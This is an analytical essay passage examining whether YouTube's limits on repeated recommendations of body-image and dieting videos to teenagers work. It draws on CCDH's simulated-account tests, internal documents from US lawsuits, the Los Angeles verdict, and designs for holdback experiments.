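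The objection about power is harder to answer. A company that can limit dieting videos can limit other subjects too, and governments may press it to do so. Le and colleagues write that Meta, the owner of Facebook, demoted some posts about COVID-19 in 2021 after pressure from the Biden administration. Meta stopped demoting political posts in early 2025, as the Trump administration came in.

Getting rid of overrides would not remove this power, because a company also decides what its ordinary ranking rewards. A published list of limited categories is easier to challenge than weights inside a model. But this defence only works if the list is complete, and YouTube's list includes "more nuanced or mature themes" without naming them.

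### Autoplay and the endless feed

Other critics think the limit does too little. If the problem is that teenagers can't stop watching, changing one video in five won't make them watch less. Beat worries about addictive features such as endless scrolling, as well as repeated exposure to videos about weight and appearance.

NEDA's survey partly supports YouTube here. People who said social media had triggered eating disorder thoughts or behaviour spent about as much time online as those who said it had not, but they saw far more weight-loss content and found it harder to avoid. In the 2024 TikTok study, people with eating disorders used the app no more than healthy people did, so a time limit would have treated both groups alike. Yet those with eating disorders said they found it much harder to stop, so app design may affect vulnerable people more even when their total time is the same.

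Kleinberg and his co-authors argue that whether a feature such as autoplay does harm depends on the videos it plays, just as a host who keeps refilling a bowl does no harm if the bowl holds salad. On this view, limiting the videos and slowing the feed work best together, since each makes up for some of the other's failures. If the classifier misses a dieting video, a natural stopping point gives the viewer a chance to leave before the next one.

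YouTube turns autoplay off by default for teenagers, but the Shorts feed has no end. In 2023, YouTube announced that break reminders would appear every 60 minutes by default. At 30 seconds a video, a teenager could watch 120 Shorts before the first reminder.

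## What do tests with simulated teenage accounts show?

Outsiders can test YouTube's overrides by opening an account with a birth date that makes its owner 13 and recording what YouTube recommends, though they can't switch the overrides off to see what changes. The best-known tests of this kind come from CCDH, a campaign group then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which looked at the recommendations shown beside videos promoting eating disorders. According to CCDH's *Child safety* page, about one in three of these recommendations was harmful in 2024, and about one in nine in 2026.

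This is good evidence that YouTube got better at keeping teenagers away from videos that break its rules, but weak evidence about the repeat limit. CCDH's 2024 method cleared the account's history before each trial, so no earlier viewing could count toward the limit.

### The 2024 tests

For *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm*, published in December 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) chose 100 starting videos for its imaginary girl to watch. Researchers searched YouTube for 20 words and phrases linked to eating disorders and picked the videos from the top ten results. They used only videos they considered harmful, meaning those that promoted or glamorised eating disorders, showed behaviour a viewer could copy, or bullied people about their weight in the context of eating disorders.

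They then opened an account for a 13-year-old girl and used a VPN to make it appear to be in the United States. Between 24 July and 2 August they loaded each starting video and recorded the first ten recommendations in Up Next. The account deleted its viewing history automatically and used no cookies, so each of the 100 simulations was close to a first visit. At least two researchers had to agree on how to classify each recommendation.

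| Type of video | Recommendations out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful eating disorder videos | 344 |
| Other videos about eating disorders or weight loss | 294 |
| Unrelated videos | 362 |

CCDH also combined the top two rows into a total of 638 recommendations about eating disorders or weight loss. That total is a poor measure of harm because it includes a Stanford Medicine lecture on calories and a short film about the damage eating disorders do. The 344 recommendations matter more because CCDH judged that all of those videos broke YouTube's rules and should not have been on the site. They averaged 388,000 views. Fifty of the 1,000 recommendations contained material about self-harm or suicide.

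CCDH took its definition of harm from rules that YouTube introduced in April 2023. YouTube's *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content* explains that, under those rules, a video about recovery, or one with enough educational or artistic context, can stay up but may get an age restriction or a crisis panel. A crisis panel is a box that directs viewers to a helpline or similar support.

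Some press coverage made the test sound milder or broader than it was. The simulated girl began with videos that CCDH thought YouTube should have removed, but CBS News described a girl watching videos about weight loss, diet or exercise for the first time. The Independent wrote that the test helped to analyse how often a real American teenager would encounter such videos, but it can't show that because it doesn't measure how many teenagers ever open one of the starting videos. A girl who never opens one might see almost none of this material.

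CCDH itself overstated its findings when it wrote that YouTube pushes girls "further into a potentially dangerous rabbit hole". That implies the recommendations get worse as a viewer keeps watching, but the researchers recorded only one step of recommendations. All the starting videos were harmful and about a third of the recommended ones were, so a girl who picked a recommendation at random would usually have moved to something less harmful. A third is still an alarming share for videos that YouTube says it bans.

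In November 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2025) ran a smaller version of the American test with an account in Ireland, using ten starting videos. Of the 100 recommendations, 33 were harmful and 72 concerned eating disorders or weight loss. These results are very close to the American ones, although the two samples shared some videos and so were not fully independent.

### What YouTube did about reported videos

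CCDH reported 100 of the harmful videos from the American test through YouTube's reporting form. Two weeks later, YouTube had removed 17, put an age restriction on one, added a crisis panel to another and taken no action on the remaining 81.

In the Irish test, CCDH reported 28 videos and says YouTube failed to act on 22 of them, or 79%. That figure is too low, because three of the other six were unavailable only because their creator had made them private. YouTube itself acted on three of the 28, removing two and age-restricting one.

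These results can also be evidence against CCDH's findings. If YouTube's moderators watched all 100 American videos and concluded that 81 were acceptable, the researchers were much stricter than the moderators. Applying the moderators' rate of 19% to the 344 harmful recommendations would leave about 65, or 6.5% of all recommendations.

That figure is probably far too low. CCDH found that YouTube removed some videos of extremely restricted eating but left up others that showed even more extreme restriction, so the moderators don't seem to have consistently applied a milder standard than CCDH's. YouTube's reporting form also had no category for eating disorders. When CCDH published its next report in 2026, Google removed the videos featured in it for breaking YouTube's rules, though CCDH had presumably featured its clearest examples.

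### The 2026 repeat

CCDH repeated its 2024 experiment and published the results on 14 July 2026 as *Up Next: Anorexia Algorithm*. The fullest press account of the British part is *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026), a BBC story republished by Citinewsroom in Ghana. Researchers used an account for a 13-year-old girl to view ten potentially harmful videos about dieting and body image, and analysed 100 recommendations from Up Next. One in ten was harmful, compared with one in four in 2024. Accounts in the United States and the EU gave similar results.

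| Test | Starting videos | Recommendations | Harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, July–August 2024 | 100 | 1,000 | 34% |
| Ireland, November 2024 | 10 | 100 | 33% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 10 | 100 | about 25% |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | 10 | 100 | about 10% |
| Average of US, UK and EU, 2026 | – | – | about 11% |

The harmful videos that remained were clear-cut cases, including a compilation idealising extreme thinness and a video promoting a dangerously restrictive diet. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said the results showed that YouTube "is capable of making its recommendation systems safer" (Gutelle, 2026, *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do*). CCDH credits new British and European laws for the improvement, though its test can't separate their effect from that of any other changes YouTube made in those two years.

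Google told the BBC that it had a "steadfast" commitment to stopping the spread of harmful content. It said that YouTube bans videos that encourage eating disorders or give instructions for them, but lets people share stories of recovery, and that it works with experts including Britain's National Health Service. Howse (2026) reported a similar statement in *YouTube calls safety ‘top priority’ after study into child eating-disorder content*. In the BBC story, Google did not dispute CCDH's numbers or offer its own.

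### Crisis panels

Test accounts work best for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a safety feature exists in a given country. In a DSA risk assessment published in November 2024, Google described crisis panels as an "important part of the suite of health products on YouTube". The following month, CCDH tested for the panels from each of the EU's 27 countries, using five searches and five videos about eating disorders. The panels appeared in all ten tests in France and all ten in Germany, but in none of the 250 tests in the other 25 countries.

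The panels, which Google had cited as a protection, were missing from most of the EU. CCDH estimated that this left 224 million users without them, but it based that figure on YouTube's advertising audience aged 18 and over, so the figure doesn't show how many teenagers were affected.

By 2026 YouTube was showing panels on several searches connected with eating disorders, including some that use abbreviations, according to Gutelle. But none of the harmful videos that YouTube recommended to the British account had a panel, Citinewsroom reported, although panels did appear on other videos about diet and body image that CCDH didn't consider harmful. Gutelle counts dozens of harmful videos without a panel. According to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026), CCDH complained that panels didn't consistently appear where viewers need them most.

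The milder videos got the panels, which fits YouTube's rules. YouTube is supposed to put panels on eating disorder videos that it allows and remove the others. A harmful video that stayed up without a panel is therefore probably one that YouTube's software didn't recognise as being about eating disorders.

The panels can therefore help outsiders tell whether the classifier or the rule is at fault, which they usually can't do, as the invented list of 20 recommendations showed. In the 2024 American test, one of the harmful videos had a crisis panel under it, and another opened with a warning about suicide and self-harm. (Both also carried advertising.) YouTube had recognised that these videos were sensitive and still showed them to a simulated 13-year-old, so the classifier was not solely at fault. In the 2026 British test, none of the harmful recommendations CCDH found had a panel. This would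 fit a system that now mostly withholds the videos it recognises as sensitive and recommends the ones it misses.

This is a guess, because the British sample had only about ten harmful videos and YouTube may use separate models for panels and recommendations. Future tests could easily record whether YouTube had labelled each harmful video, which would reveal more about the cause than the share of harmful videos alone.

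### Could the fall be chance?

The 2026 result depends on a small number of starting videos. If CCDH collected 100 recommendations in each of the three places, one in nine is about 33 out of 300. The usual formula for a 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with a sample, gives

0.111 ± 1.96 × √(0.111 × 0.889 / 300)

or about 8% to 15%. This formula treats the recommendations as 300 separate draws. In reality YouTube chooses all ten Up Next videos partly to match the one that is playing, so one starting video might bring eight harmful recommendations and another none. Statisticians allow for such clustering by multiplying the variance by

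1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of recommendations for each starting video, and ρ measures how alike those recommendations are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all harmful or all harmless together). With m at 10 and ρ at 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large, so 300 recommendations give as much information as about 107 independent ones. The values of ρ in this table are guesses.

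| ρ | United States, 2024 (344 of 1,000) | All three places, 2026 (about 33 of 300) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31% to 37% | 8% to 15% |
| 0.2 | 29% to 39% | 5% to 17% |
| 0.5 | 27% to 41% | 3% to 19% |

The intervals are far apart even in the bottom row. They still wouldn't overlap if CCDH had used the same ten starting videos in all three places, which would make m 30. With ρ at 0.2, the 2026 interval would then run from 2% to 20%. Random variation in sampling is therefore a poor explanation for the overall fall.

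The British figures are less certain on their own. Harmful videos fell from 25 to 10 in 100, but each number comes from ten starting videos. If ρ is 0.2, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 2. A claim about Britain alone, such as the effect of a British law, would need a bigger test.

### Better recommendations, or fewer bad videos?

YouTube could have reduced the share of harmful recommendations without changing its recommendation algorithm. In the 2024 American test, 344 recommendations were harmful and 656 were not. If YouTube had removed 76% of the harmful videos from the site and changed nothing else, about 82 harmful recommendations would have remained alongside the 656 others, or one in nine. If the recommendations that replaced the removed ones were harmful at that same rate, removal alone would account for the entire improvement.

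Removal would protect teenagers better than demotion, but it isn't an improvement in how YouTube ranks what it allows.

The share of recommendations that were permitted videos about dieting and eating disorders would help to distinguish the two explanations. In the American test in 2024, it was 29%. After the removals in this example, it would rise to 40% (294 out of 738), because permitted videos would fill some of the gaps. If YouTube had instead begun recommending fewer videos of any kind about dieting to teenagers, the share should have fallen. CCDH's summary of the 2026 test and the press coverage give only the share of harmful videos, which would drop in either case.

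The starting videos may also have changed. In 2024 CCDH found them by searching for harmful videos, and YouTube then had two years to remove such videos from the results. If the most extreme ones were gone by 2026, the researchers would have had to start with milder videos, and Up Next would have recommended milder videos in turn. Teenagers making the same searches would benefit from this too, but it means that the 2026 test doesn't show what YouTube would now recommend next to the videos from 2024.

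YouTube might also fix only the problems that testers publicize. CCDH published several of its search terms and many of its example videos, so YouTube could remove those videos and add panels to those searches while doing little about others. Nothing in the results suggests that YouTube did only this. Researchers could check by keeping some search terms secret and comparing their results with those for the published terms.

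### The casual viewer and the determined one

A fall from one in three to one in nine doesn't help every teenager equally. For a girl who opens a harmful video out of curiosity and then picks recommendations at random, the chance that her next three picks would all be harmful was 0.344³, or about 4%, in 2024. At one in nine, it is about 0.14%, roughly a thirtieth of what it was, because the threefold reduction applies to each pick.

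A girl who is looking for these videos doesn't pick at random. All she needs is for one of the ten recommendations to be harmful. If each has the same independent chance, the probability of finding at least one was

1 − 0.656¹⁰ = 99%

in 2024, and at one in nine it is

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69%

So she would still find another harmful video next to most of those she opens. This calculation ignores clustering, which would lower both percentages. For example, if all ten harmful recommendations in the British test had appeared beside one starting video, the other nine lists would have contained no harmful video for her to open next. The average would still be 10% if each list had contained one, so testers should publish the number of harmful videos in each list as well as the total.

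Determined viewers are the biggest concern, given the experiments that found that images of thin bodies mainly affect people already at risk. Alexandra Johnson, who managed the research at CCDH, told the BBC that for vulnerable viewers "a small algorithmic nudge can be enough". CCDH's tests don't measure whether watching the videos harmed anyone, but they suggest that the improvement for determined viewers is smaller than the headline figure.

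### Why the tests barely touch the repeat limit

CCDH's main figure counts videos that YouTube bans, so it doesn't measure whether the repeat limit works, because that limit covers permitted videos. If YouTube had no banned videos left, the figure would be zero, but a teenager could still get 100 permitted weight-loss videos in a row.

Clearing the history suits the study of a first encounter and makes the simulations easy to compare. But a limit that counts what a viewer has seen over a day or a week can't affect an account with no history. The limit had been running in the United States for about eight months when CCDH did its American test, and the results could have been the same whether the limit worked perfectly over longer periods or not at all.

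On average, 3.4 of the ten American recommendations were harmful and another 2.9 were about eating disorders or weight loss. Many of the harmful ones celebrated extreme thinness, so they should have fallen into a limited category as well as a banned one. If YouTube allowed only one such video in any five consecutive slots, a list of ten could contain at most two. The averages suggest that YouTube's limit was looser than this, missed many of the videos, or didn't apply within a single Up Next list. They don't prove it, because some of the harmful videos, such as those mocking fat people, may fall outside the limited categories or be spread across several of them.

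To test the limit properly, researchers would have to let each account's viewing history build up. They could open 20 pairs of accounts, with one account in each pair aged 13 and the other 18, have them all watch the same dozen permitted fitness videos, and count how many similar videos YouTube recommends to each over the next two weeks. If the limit works, the younger accounts should get fewer, and the gap should widen as the viewing adds up. Repeating the test with chess videos, which the limit doesn't cover, would show whether YouTube simply gives teenagers more varied recommendations on every subject.

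CCDH, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, has since used a method closer to this on TikTok. *Protect Kids from Online Harm* describes how the group's accounts followed the recommendations for two hours.

### Comparing a 13-year-old with an adult

CCDH's published YouTube results don't include an adult account for comparison, so they can't show how much any override for teenagers achieved. In 2024, 34% of recommendations to the simulated teenage account were harmful. If an 18-year-old's account had got the same share, the overrides would have made no visible difference, whereas a share of 60% would mean they had prevented nearly half the exposure.

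Researchers had simulated 13-year-old and 18-year-old accounts scroll through recommendations on several video platforms without searching for anything. On YouTube, 15% of the videos recommended to the 13-year-old accounts were harmful, compared with 8.17% for the 18-year-old accounts, which is the opposite of what YouTube intends. The younger accounts encountered harmful videos after an average of about three minutes.

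This result is more worrying than CCDH's because the accounts hadn't started with anything harmful, but less alarming because most of the harm recorded across the platforms was of low severity. It also doesn't prove that the overrides make things worse. A recommender reacts to small differences in what an account watches, so two accounts of the same age can get very different recommendations, and a comparison of ages needs many accounts before the average means much. But if the protections for minors worked, younger accounts should have seen less harmful content than older ones, and there was no sign that they did.

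### How far a test account resembles a teenager

Each test account is registered to a 13-year-old, so the results apply to teenagers whose age YouTube knows. Teenagers whom YouTube mistakes for adults may get less protection than CCDH's simulated girl did.

Unlike a real teenager's account, the simulated account has no subscriptions or past interests, so YouTube has little besides the current video on which to base its recommendations. After opening one bad video, a girl who mostly watches music and football might get fewer harmful recommendations than the test account, because YouTube would mix in her usual subjects, while a girl who has been watching dieting videos for months might get more. The tests don't show what either girl would be recommended, although YouTube designed the repeat limit for viewers like the second.

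CCDH also tested only the Up Next panel. It left out Shorts in 2024 because Shorts has no such panel, and it didn't record the homepage. A harmful starting video should have the most influence on Up Next. The homepage relies more on past viewing, so it might show much less harmful content to a new account, or much more to an old one. Shorts may matter more than either because it closely resembles TikTok.

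Finally, each test covers only a few days. CCDH collected its American recommendations over ten days in the summer of 2024 and published them more than four months later. By then, YouTube had extended the repeat limit to the rest of the world. A single test can therefore be out of date by the time it is published. Repeating the test regularly, with more starting videos and some accounts that keep their history, would cost little and show whether the improvement lasts.

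## What has YouTube measured, and what would show that the limits work?

YouTube could test the repeat limit by switching it off for a random group of teenagers and comparing them with the rest, which outside researchers can't do. It has published no such test, and lawyers suing the company, who have read many of its internal documents, say there is no evidence that it ran one. YouTube has measured many other things, including how late at night teenagers watch and how much autoplay increases viewing.

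### What Google tells the EU

In its 2025 risk assessment under the DSA, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, Google considered 42 possible harms from its services. It acknowledges that its estimates of the risk without safeguards don't describe actual risk, because it launches its services with safeguards already in place. Google could measure part of that risk, instead of estimating it, with a holdback experiment, in which a small random group goes without a feature.

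The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared the assessment with documents from American lawsuits. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists the measures Google told the EU it uses to protect minors on YouTube. They include fewer repeated recommendations of videos that compare physical features or idealise body types, promotion of high-quality sources, break and bedtime reminders, supervised accounts and YouTube Kids.

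Chapman and Steinberg found no figures on how many people use these measures, how many know about them or what changes as a result. The assessment does report a "violative view rate", the estimated share of all views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules. That rate can't measure the effect of the repeat limit, because the limit covers videos the rules allow.

Google concluded that its safeguards were well tailored to its services. In a separate court case, Veitch (2026) declared on YouTube's behalf that the company had invested "immense resources" in age-appropriate services, features and policies. This may well be true, but it describes the company's effort, and figures on the results are missing.

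### Reminders and autoplay

The American lawsuits forced YouTube to hand over internal documents. These span several years, so some don't describe the site as it is now, and they mix American with worldwide data.

Figures from a 2019 strategy meeting show how closely YouTube could follow teenagers' viewing. Chapman and Steinberg report that American teenagers watched an average of 88 minutes a day, and that about 7% of teenagers on YouTube watched past midnight on school nights. In a survey, 13% of users regretted how long they had stayed on YouTube in the past week, and 30% said it had cut into their sleep. Chapman and Steinberg give the respondents' age range as 13 to 24 in one place and 18 to 24 in another. If the second is right, the survey covered only young adults, although YouTube was also measuring when teenagers watched.

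YouTube knew much less about its reminders. In 2025, staff discussing goals for teenagers' wellbeing wrote that they didn't know whether the break and bedtime reminders "work" and hadn't "looked too deeply". That December, Google published an assessment that listed these reminders as a safeguard against excessive viewing.

School districts suing YouTube and other companies give more detail in a court brief, *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). A YouTube witness testified "That is unknowable" and "We don't track that" about whether people act on the reminders. An employee who asked how well the wellbeing tools were doing received counts of users who had seen the reminders. YouTube did check its business measures when it launched such features, and staff expected no change in those measures.

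YouTube could test whether the reminders work by showing one to a random half of the teenagers who have been watching for an hour, then counting how many in each half are still watching ten minutes later. It needs the group without a reminder for comparison because some teenagers who leave after a reminder were about to leave anyway. The districts go too far when they conclude that YouTube "knew they were useless", because the documents show that staff hadn't checked whether the reminders had an effect.

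YouTube measured autoplay much more carefully, because it expected the feature to increase watch time. According to Chapman and Steinberg, autoplay raised desktop viewing by 8% and total viewing by 4% as soon as it launched in 2015. Executives called it the "single most impactful launch in YouTube history". According to the districts' brief, autoplay accounted for 16% of desktop watch time soon after launch.

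Both figures can be right. Suppose people watched 100 hours on desktop computers before autoplay and 108 hours after it. Autoplayed videos would account for 16% of the 108 hours, or about 17 hours, but viewing rose by only 8. People would have watched the other roughly nine hours anyway by clicking. The same distinction matters for the repeat limit, because teenagers can watch other videos in place of the ones it removes, so YouTube doesn't lose all the time they spent on those.

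Autoplay's share of viewing roughly doubled at night. In 2021 YouTube turned it off by default for 13- to 17-year-olds, but witnesses described the switch for turning it back on as "very prominent". Google could easily tell the EU how many teenagers have turned autoplay back on and how much of their late-night viewing comes from it, but the assessment includes neither figure.

### Project VIBE

YouTube's internal name for the repeat limit was Project VIBE, short for "Volume Impacts Well Being". According to the districts, YouTube first asked experts about the mental health risks of its recommendations to teenagers in 2021, 13 years after it launched the recommender. Staff presented the project in August 2022. They planned to train a classifier to recognise videos that are harmful when watched in quantity, then use it to break up clusters of them.

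The brief cites two figures that YouTube has never announced, both from the project's documents. Someone who watched a video high in social comparison had a 45% chance of seeing two similar videos recommended beside it. Experts told YouTube that three or more such recommendations in one session were "too many".

The 45% figure appears to date from before the limit began, so YouTube could measure it again for a rough before-and-after comparison. It could use the experts' advice as the standard for success, though it has not said whether the limit enforces that advice.

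The documents also show that the limit started small, applying at first only to Up Next, which YouTube calls Watch Next internally. YouTube added Shorts in the last quarter of 2023, around the time it announced the limit to the public. The limit covered only signed-in users who had given a teenager's birth date, and they made up about 3% of daily users in the United States.

YouTube's staff seem to have remained concerned about recommendations to teenagers despite the limit. A 2024 strategy document quoted by Chapman and Steinberg lists "low quality content recommendations" that normalise unhealthy beliefs or behaviour among the biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing on the site. The phrase probably covers more than the limited categories, so the document doesn't show that the limit failed.

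The districts found no evidence that YouTube had used A/B testing, which randomly gives users different versions of a feature, to measure the project's effect. Their lawyers have an interest in stressing this, and they saw only what YouTube handed over. But a test showing that the project worked would have helped YouTube in court and with EU regulators, and the company has not cited one.

### The Los Angeles verdict

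Some of this dispute has reached a jury. The first individual plaintiff to go to trial was a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or KGM, who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that it made her mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving YouTube and Meta as the defendants (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

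Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less deliberate use. YouTube argued that it is a video service, not social media. Both companies repeatedly questioned whether the evidence involved matters that Section 230 protects.

In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It held YouTube 30% responsible and Meta 70%. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. YouTube's share of the initial $3 million would be $900,000, about what it earned from advertising every 15 minutes in 2023.

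In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that she also let the verdict stand. YouTube filed a notice of appeal on 13 July and will make its arguments in later filings.

The verdict is a finding about one person's harm and the design of the services she used. It is poor evidence about the repeat limit, because she can barely have experienced it. She was 20 at the trial, so she turned 18 in 2023 or early 2024, and YouTube announced the limit in November 2023. If the limit ever covered her, it probably did so for only a few months, after she had already used the site for years.

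The jury also didn't have to say how much of the harm came from autoplay or from recommendations, or whether a later safeguard would have prevented any of it. The verdict suggests that a jury can find YouTube's design careless even though the company had added protections such as turning autoplay off for teenagers. If YouTube wins its appeal, that won't show that the limits work either, because the court may decide it on Section 230.

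### Later trials and settlements

Since the verdict, YouTube has settled at least two cases that might have tested its design again. One was brought by Breathitt County School District in Kentucky, which was due to be the first school district to go to trial in the federal litigation. The court refused in February to decide that case without a trial (*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled with the district in May, and Meta followed, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Motley Rice.

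In June, YouTube settled with a Florida teenager who said the platforms were designed to be addictive, according to Telecompaper's *Google settles YouTube addiction legal claim in US*, which cites the BBC. In *YouTube settles early test case over social media harm to children*, Dent (2026) calls the claim an early test case.

Jury selection began in Los Angeles on 28 October for the second trial brought by individuals, which was against Meta and Snap, not YouTube. Meta settled with one of the two plaintiffs two days later, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

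Settlements don't establish whether a design does harm, and they can keep evidence from being argued over in public. But that evidence could still become public through the many other cases. Motley Rice counted 2,664 pending actions in the federal litigation in June.

The lawsuits have revealed what YouTube measured, but they may also discourage it from measuring more, because plaintiffs could use a test showing that the limit did little. Discussing a proposed trial of age checks, a manager at Snap worried that "regulators might use our small experiment against us", according to the districts' brief. YouTube has the same incentive to avoid testing, which is a good reason for regulators to require such tests instead of waiting for companies to volunteer them.

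### What a good test would measure

In the simplest design, YouTube would randomly assign a small group of teenagers to go without the repeat limit while everyone else kept it. Each teenager would have to stay in the same group across the homepage, Up Next and Shorts for several months. Because the groups would be random, a difference between them too large to be chance could be attributed to the limit rather than to changes in the news, the school year or what creators upload.

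YouTube would need five kinds of result:

| Outcome | What to count | Result that would count against the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Limited videos recommended and watched per week, from every part of the site | Little difference between the groups |
| Long runs | Sessions with three or more such recommendations | A lower average, but as many long runs |
| Wellbeing | Survey answers about body image, mood, sleep and regret | No difference, or worse answers with the limit |
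| Searches | Limited videos that teenagers find for themselves | A rise that cancels out most of the reduction |
| Viewing time | Total minutes, and minutes after midnight | Does not show failure, but shows the cost |

To count exposure, YouTube should have people label a random sample of the recommended videos without knowing which group each teenager is in. It shouldn't use the classifier that applies the limit, because any video the classifier missed would be neither limited nor counted.

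An average can hide what happens to the teenagers at greatest risk. Suppose the limit cuts recommendations of dieting videos from two a week to one for most teenagers, but a small group still gets 50 a week. The average would fall even though the limit hadn't helped that group. YouTube should therefore also publish the results for the most exposed 1% and 5% of teenagers.

YouTube needs to count views from searches separately, because a determined viewer can search for videos that it recommends less often. For example, a teenager without the limit might watch ten dieting videos a week from recommendations and two from searches. With the limit, the same teenager might watch four from recommendations and five from searches. Viewing from recommendations would have fallen by 60%, but total viewing of dieting videos would have fallen only from 12 to nine, or 25%. A company that reported only the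 60% fall would greatly overstate the benefit, even though the figure was accurate.

Wellbeing is the hardest outcome to measure, and the only one that would show whether the limit helps anybody. YouTube could build on an internal strategy called the Wellbeing Vision, which attributes most of the site's negative effects to four behaviours: late-night use, habitual heavy use, unintentional use and problematic content. The strategy proposes measuring them by combining users' own reports with records of what they do. Chapman and Steinberg want companies to include both kinds of measure in their routine A/B tests.

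### How many teenagers would it need?

Exposure is easy to measure because YouTube records it for everyone. Wellbeing needs a much larger experiment, since the expected effect is small and few people answer surveys. The usual formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here n is the number of answers needed from each group, and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

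In the review of experiments described earlier, idealised images raised body dissatisfaction by an average of 0.03 standard deviations, and by 0.34 among people at risk of an eating disorder. If the limit improved the average teenager's answers by 0.03, each group would need

15.7 / 0.03² ≈ 17,400 answers

The table shows how the number changes if the limit helps only teenagers at risk, assuming that one teenager in 20 is at risk and that one in 20 answers the survey.

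| Whom the limit helps and whom YouTube surveys | d | Answers per group | Invitations per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps everyone slightly; survey everyone | 0.03 | 17,400 | 348,000 |
| Helps only those at risk; survey everyone | 0.017 | 54,300 | 1,086,000 |
| Helps only those at risk; survey only them | 0.34 | 136 | 2,700 |

These effects come from brief experiments with images, so a limit that removes some videos over several months could have a larger or smaller effect. The survey will also miss some of the harm if the people who feel worst are less likely to answer, and sending more invitations won't correct this.

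YouTube could run a study on this scale, although no outside researcher could recruit enough people. An internal document estimated that 69 million teenagers used the site, so even the two groups of 1.1 million each would be only about 3% of them. YouTube therefore has little basis for claiming that the effect is too small to measure.

The trial in the last row would be indefensible, even though it needs so few people. YouTube would have to work out who was at risk of an eating disorder and then take a safeguard away from half of them.

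### What would the limit cost in viewing time?

YouTube hasn't published how much the repeat limit reduces viewing. Its published experiments with other changes suggest that ranking by something other than immediate engagement can reduce viewing only slightly, or even make up the loss.

Wu and colleagues designed a formula for long-term satisfaction that raised YouTube's measure of that satisfaction. Wang, Soldo and colleagues tested a more varied homepage, which slightly increased daily use. The switch away from clicks in 2012 cut views sharply but increased the time people spent watching.

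These results are encouraging, but they come from changes that YouTube made to please viewers and bring them back. Engineers are also more likely to write papers about changes that succeeded. A limit on videos that some teenagers badly want to watch might reduce viewing more, particularly among the heaviest viewers.

Even so, the total loss of viewing is probably tiny. In the invented list of 20 recommendations, the limit reduced one teenager's viewing from 114 minutes to 104, about 9%. If one teenager in 20 had a list like that and the others lost nothing, teenagers' total viewing would fall by 0.44%. If the teenagers covered by the limit account for 3% of all viewing, in line with their share of daily users in the United States, YouTube would lose about 0.013% of its total viewing, roughly one three-hundredth of what autoplay added.

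That estimate could be several times too low without changing the conclusion. Identifying more teenagers would cost YouTube much more than spacing out their videos, because it doesn't show personalised advertising to users it treats as minors. Neal Mohan, its chief executive, testified that by February 2025 the company was "willing to take that financial hit" to infer ages in the United States, because the models had become good enough. The districts argue that YouTube had delayed because it feared losing revenue. YouTube's forecast of the cost is blacked out in the public version of their brief.

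### Would withholding the limit be ethical?

Jessica DiVento Dzuban, formerly YouTube's global head of mental health, gave the company's best reason for not running a holdback experiment. She hypothesized that teenagers would be at greater risk without Project VIBE. Testing this was "likely unethical", she argued, because YouTube would be exposing some of them to material it believed to be harmful.

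The districts read too much into this when they treat it as an admission that YouTube had endangered children for more than a decade. A hypothesis isn't a finding, and it is normal to be careful with children before the evidence is available. But her objection is hard to reconcile with how slowly YouTube extended the limit to Shorts, to other countries and to American teenagers who had given an adult's birth date. The delays left far more teenagers unprotected than any experiment would have needed, and YouTube learned nothing from them because it hadn't chosen those teenagers at random.

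Doctors testing treatments generally consider it acceptable to withhold one at random when experts are unsure whether it helps. It is uncertain whether the repeat limit helps, because the studies of repeated exposure are few and mixed, and a limit may also hide videos that help people recover. There is much less doubt for teenagers who already have an eating disorder. A holdback experiment should exclude anyone who has searched for terms linked to eating disorders or self-harm, require consent from teenagers and parents, and stop early if an independent panel sees signs of harm. These precautions would make the experiment safer but less informative, because it would leave out many of the teenagers whom the limit might help most.

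YouTube could learn most of what it needs without lifting the limit for anyone. For a sample of teenagers, its system could record the recommendations that the ordinary ranking would have produced, without showing them, and compare them with the ones each teenager saw. This would directly measure how many videos the limit removes. It wouldn't show what the teenagers would have watched without the limit, or how they would have felt.

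To find that out, YouTube could run a test that keeps the present limit for half of the teenagers and gives the other half a stricter one. If the stricter limit improved wellbeing, YouTube could extend it to all teenagers. If it made no difference, that wouldn't prove the present limit useless, because the present limit may already provide most of the benefit.

YouTube can also randomise the order in which it introduces a safeguard, since it rarely gives a new feature to everyone on the same day anyway. In August 2025 it began inferring ages in the United States with a small group of users. If it chose them at random, it already has, in effect, a holdback experiment comparing teenagers newly recognised as minors with similar teenagers who were still getting an adult's recommendations. The newly recognised minors received the other protections for minors at the same time, so comparing the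 two groups' wellbeing would test all the protections together. But YouTube could still count how many limited videos it recommended to each group, and let outside researchers check the result.

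## How do other platforms' overrides compare?

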